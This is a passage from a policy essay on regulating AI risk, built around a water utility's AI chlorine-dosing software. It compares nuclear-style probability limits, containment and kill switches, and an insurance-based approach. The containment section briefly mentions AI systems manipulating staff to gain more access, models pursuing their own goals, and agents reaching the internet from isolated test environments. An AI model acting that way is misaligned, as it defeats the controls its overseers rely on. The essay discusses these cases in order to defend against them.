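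Farber also recommends considering a method from the research organisation RAND. Analysts test a plan under hundreds or even hundreds of thousands of combinations of assumptions, look for the conditions in which it fails, redesign it and test it again. They want a plan that works tolerably well in most futures rather than the best plan for one. The utility might find that its control system fails whenever that system and the AI rely on the same sensor, and might fix this by adding a second sensor for a few thousand dollars. The analysts can still miss a failure that none of their assumptions includes. Farber doesn't think any one method suits every case, and would require agencies to explain which they used and why.

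### Numerical limits, as in nuclear safety

A regulator can set a maximum probability for an accident instead of comparing options, and make operators show that they stay below it. Farber calls this a reliability constraint. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long used a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core. British safety regulators generally treat a member of the public's yearly risk of death as intolerable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those figures, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

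Engineers estimate the probability of an accident by tracing the ways it could happen. Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside power once in 20 years and then needs at least one of two diesel generators to cool the core. If each generator fails to start one time in 50, and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 2,500. The yearly probability of losing all power is then 1 in 50,000. If a flood or contaminated fuel also disables both generators at once one time in 500, the probability rises to about 1 in 8,300.

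A numerical limit on risk works fairly well for nuclear reactors because engineers have real failure rates for the parts. Hundreds of plants use similar pumps, valves and generators, and their staff test them regularly. Physicists understand how a core overheats, and plant designs change slowly. The limit is also only one of several protections. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission prohibits a reactor from operating until it is safe enough.

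Even with these advantages, the limits have not guaranteed safety. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five cores have partly or wholly melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one for every 4,000 reactor-years. The reactors had different designs and regulators, so the record doesn't show that any particular plant exceeds the benchmark. But three of the five melted at Fukushima after a single tsunami flooded most of the backup generators, the kind of shared cause that calculations can easily underestimate. A regulator that relies on numbers may also ignore a danger it can't quantify. According to Kaminski, the US commission refused to consider terrorist attacks for this reason.

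AI lacks most of what makes nuclear limits workable. Engineers can't measure how often one part of a model fails on its own, as they can with a generator, because a model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters acting together. Past failure rates may also be misleading, because developers replace models within months and attackers can search for an input that makes a model fail. If a regulator set the dosing software a limit of 1 in 10,000, the utility couldn't determine whether it met the limit.

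The regulator could apply the limit to the equipment around the AI instead. The utility would assume that the AI will propose a lethal dose once a year, and install two devices to block it, each failing at most one time in 100. Engineers can check each device with about 300 tests. If the devices share no sensor, software or power supply, and staff disconnect the AI after the first blocked dose, the yearly probability of a poisoning is at most about 1 in 10,000. Someone has to check that the devices are independent, but this approach doesn't require an estimate of the model's reliability.

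### Limits on what the AI can do

Blocking devices are one way to limit what an AI system can do when it fails. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, recommend a wider set of limits. They don't estimate how likely a loss of control is. Because researchers don't yet understand well enough what AI systems can do or tend to do, the playbook focuses on things an organisation can control now: the setting in which it uses the system, the resources and tools the system can reach, and what it authorises the system to do with them.

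The utility would first recognise that dosing is a high-stakes use and work out what else would fail if dosing failed. It would then ask whether the AI needs each of its connections. Dosing software has to read the chlorine sensors, but it probably doesn't need access to the internet or the alarm settings. Where the AI needs access, the utility would give it the least authority the task requires, such as permission to change the dose within a fixed band. Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed staff into giving them more access, so the operator on shift shouldn't be able to grant that access alone.

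The utility also needs a way to return to manual control, a requirement that Montana's legislators dropped. Kaminski lists kill switches, emergency training and fixed shutdown thresholds among the tools that AI laws underuse. At the treatment works, the threshold might be a chlorine reading at which the operator must disconnect the AI and set the pump by hand. She should practise this regularly, so that when the threshold is reached she only has to decide whether the reading is genuine.

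These limits offer some protection against a software bug, a hacker and a model pursuing goals of its own, even if the utility doesn't know which is most likely. Many are also cheap. A mechanical stop on the pump might cost so little that it would pass a break-even test at a probability of 1 in a million. It would also satisfy Rawls's condition for maximin, because the utility gives up very little by installing it.

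Tighter limits remove some of the AI's benefits. If sewage suddenly enters the river upstream, the works may need a much higher dose than the fixed band allows. Giving the AI no permissions would be safest but would lose its benefits, so the utility still has to judge how much performance to give up for more protection, and probabilities affect that judgement. Barriers can also fail, as when OpenAI's agents reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be isolated from it.

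The utility can soften the trade-off by letting the AI request a dose outside the band and requiring an operator to approve it. It can also put the most important limits in physical equipment, which a program can't rewrite. But Stix and colleagues expect growing commercial and strategic pressure to use AI in riskier settings and give it wider access. A regulator could respond by requiring a new assessment whenever an organisation expands what its AI can reach or do. That would be better timed than a yearly review, which might come eleven months after the utility connected the software to its alarms.

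### Learning from use

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, doubts that planning of this kind can prevent truly unexpected harm from generative AI. Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, she argues that risk management assumes knowledge of outcomes that nobody has, because the systems keep adapting and the organisations that use them are also complex and changing. She concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and recommends that regulators write rules for particular uses and concentrate on redress and insurance.

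The International Center for Law & Economics makes a related argument in comments to the White House science office. It proposes applying existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while officials gather evidence. It argues that waiting has an "option value" because regulating too early may impose costs that a government can't later reverse.

This approach suits harms that are small, frequent and easy to put right. If the dosing software wastes chemicals or makes the water taste bad, customers complain within days, the utility refunds them and the vendor fixes the fault. A rule written in advance might have guarded against the wrong problem. Lawsuits can also help regulators learn, and Kaminski criticises AI risk regulation for lacking this feedback.

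Waiting is harder to defend when the first failure could be a disaster. Sunstein agrees that delay can turn uncertainty into measurable risk, but many people can die in the meantime, and the lack of information that makes officials want to wait also prevents them from calculating the harm from waiting. Redress is also limited, because the utility has $100 million in assets and insurance to cover a $2 billion loss, and no payment can compensate the people who died.

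Supporters can reply that the law could require insurance that covers more of the loss. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI and strict liability for some of its harms, which means victims needn't prove carelessness. An insurer could then refuse to cover the utility until it installed the control system.

Insurers, however, have been cutting back their coverage of AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an April 2026 report by the news site The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS adds that many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as effectively prohibited. Compulsory insurance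 could therefore stop the experimentation that Howell wants to protect.

A government could share the largest losses, as the United States does for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and to contribute to a common pool after a serious accident, but it caps their total liability. A pool for water utilities would pay victims more than one bankrupt company could. But it would do little to prevent accidents unless utilities with weaker safeguards had to contribute more.

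Under Howell's approach, the utility could probably run the AI without the control system if it had insurance and a plan for compensating people. A more cautious way to learn would be for the vendor to install each new version at one village works first, with an operator approving every dose, and add larger sites gradually. The first common fault would then affect a few hundred people instead of a thousand cities. But a fault that appears only once in 10,000 years of operation would probably go unnoticed at every stage, so the pump would still need its mechanical stop.

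### What risk regulation leaves out

Kaminski also questions what happens when lawmakers treat AI's harms as risks in the first place. She traces AI risk laws to four older models, which had different purposes:

- US agencies developed a quantitative model between the 1960s and 1980s. They measure a harm and usually compare the costs and benefits of reducing it.
- The National Environmental Policy Act uses assessments for democratic oversight. An agency publishes the expected effects of a project before it begins, so that the public can debate them.
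- A model from Britain directs enforcement. Regulators score firms or activities by risk and spend most of their inspection time on the highest scores. Kaminski considers the EU's AI Act a descendant of this model.
- Enterprise risk management is a company's own system for reducing its risks. NIST's framework belongs here.

Legislators often combine these models without saying so, and their purposes can conflict. The utility's engineers may write less frankly about what could go wrong if it has to publish its assessment, but residents can't challenge an assessment that it keeps private.

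Kaminski finds that these laws usually do little to compensate victims and work poorly for harms that are hard to measure, such as a loss of dignity or privacy. They can also make a policy decision look technical. For example, US regulators used a factor of 100 to convert the results of animal tests of carcinogens in food into limits for people. The factor looked scientific, but the regulators had chosen it partly by intuition. Setting an "acceptable" probability of poisoning a city would also be a policy decision that looks technical.

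Fry (2025) argues in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that before anyone calculates a risk, someone has to decide which outcomes are bad, who might suffer them, whose harm matters and how much harm is tolerable. In Fry's view, those decisions tend to reflect the interests of people who already have influence, and the calculation then makes the decisions look objective. Fry cites food safety research that found France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK scored risks very differently under the same EU rules.

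The utility makes such decisions when it defines a dangerous dose. A concentration that is harmless to a healthy adult might injure an infant or someone on dialysis. Kaminski says that risk analysts have often used an average adult white man as their standard, which leaves out people whose needs differ from his. The utility also has to decide how much each death adds to its $2 billion figure. If it used lost earnings, a failure in a poor district would count for less than the same failure in a rich one. State legislators made a similar decision when they defined a catastrophe as more than 50 casualties.

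Defenders of risk regulation, whose case Fry also sets out, reply that regulators don't have the staff or money to examine every AI system equally closely. Ranking risks lets them concentrate on threats to life and fundamental rights and leave harmless products alone. Defenders can add that the alternatives involve the same choices. A court that awards damages for lost earnings also values some lives above others, and a legislature that bans a technology has decided that its victims matter more than the people it would have helped.

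This is a good answer to anyone who wants to abandon risk regulation, but neither critic proposes that. Kaminski says risk regulation may be a "good-enough fit" for AI and is arguably well suited to precautions against wide-scale catastrophes. Fry suggests combining several kinds of regulation. The answer is less convincing when the choices aren't published. If the utility publishes its definition of a dangerous dose and the value it puts on a death, residents can object before the AI is switched on.
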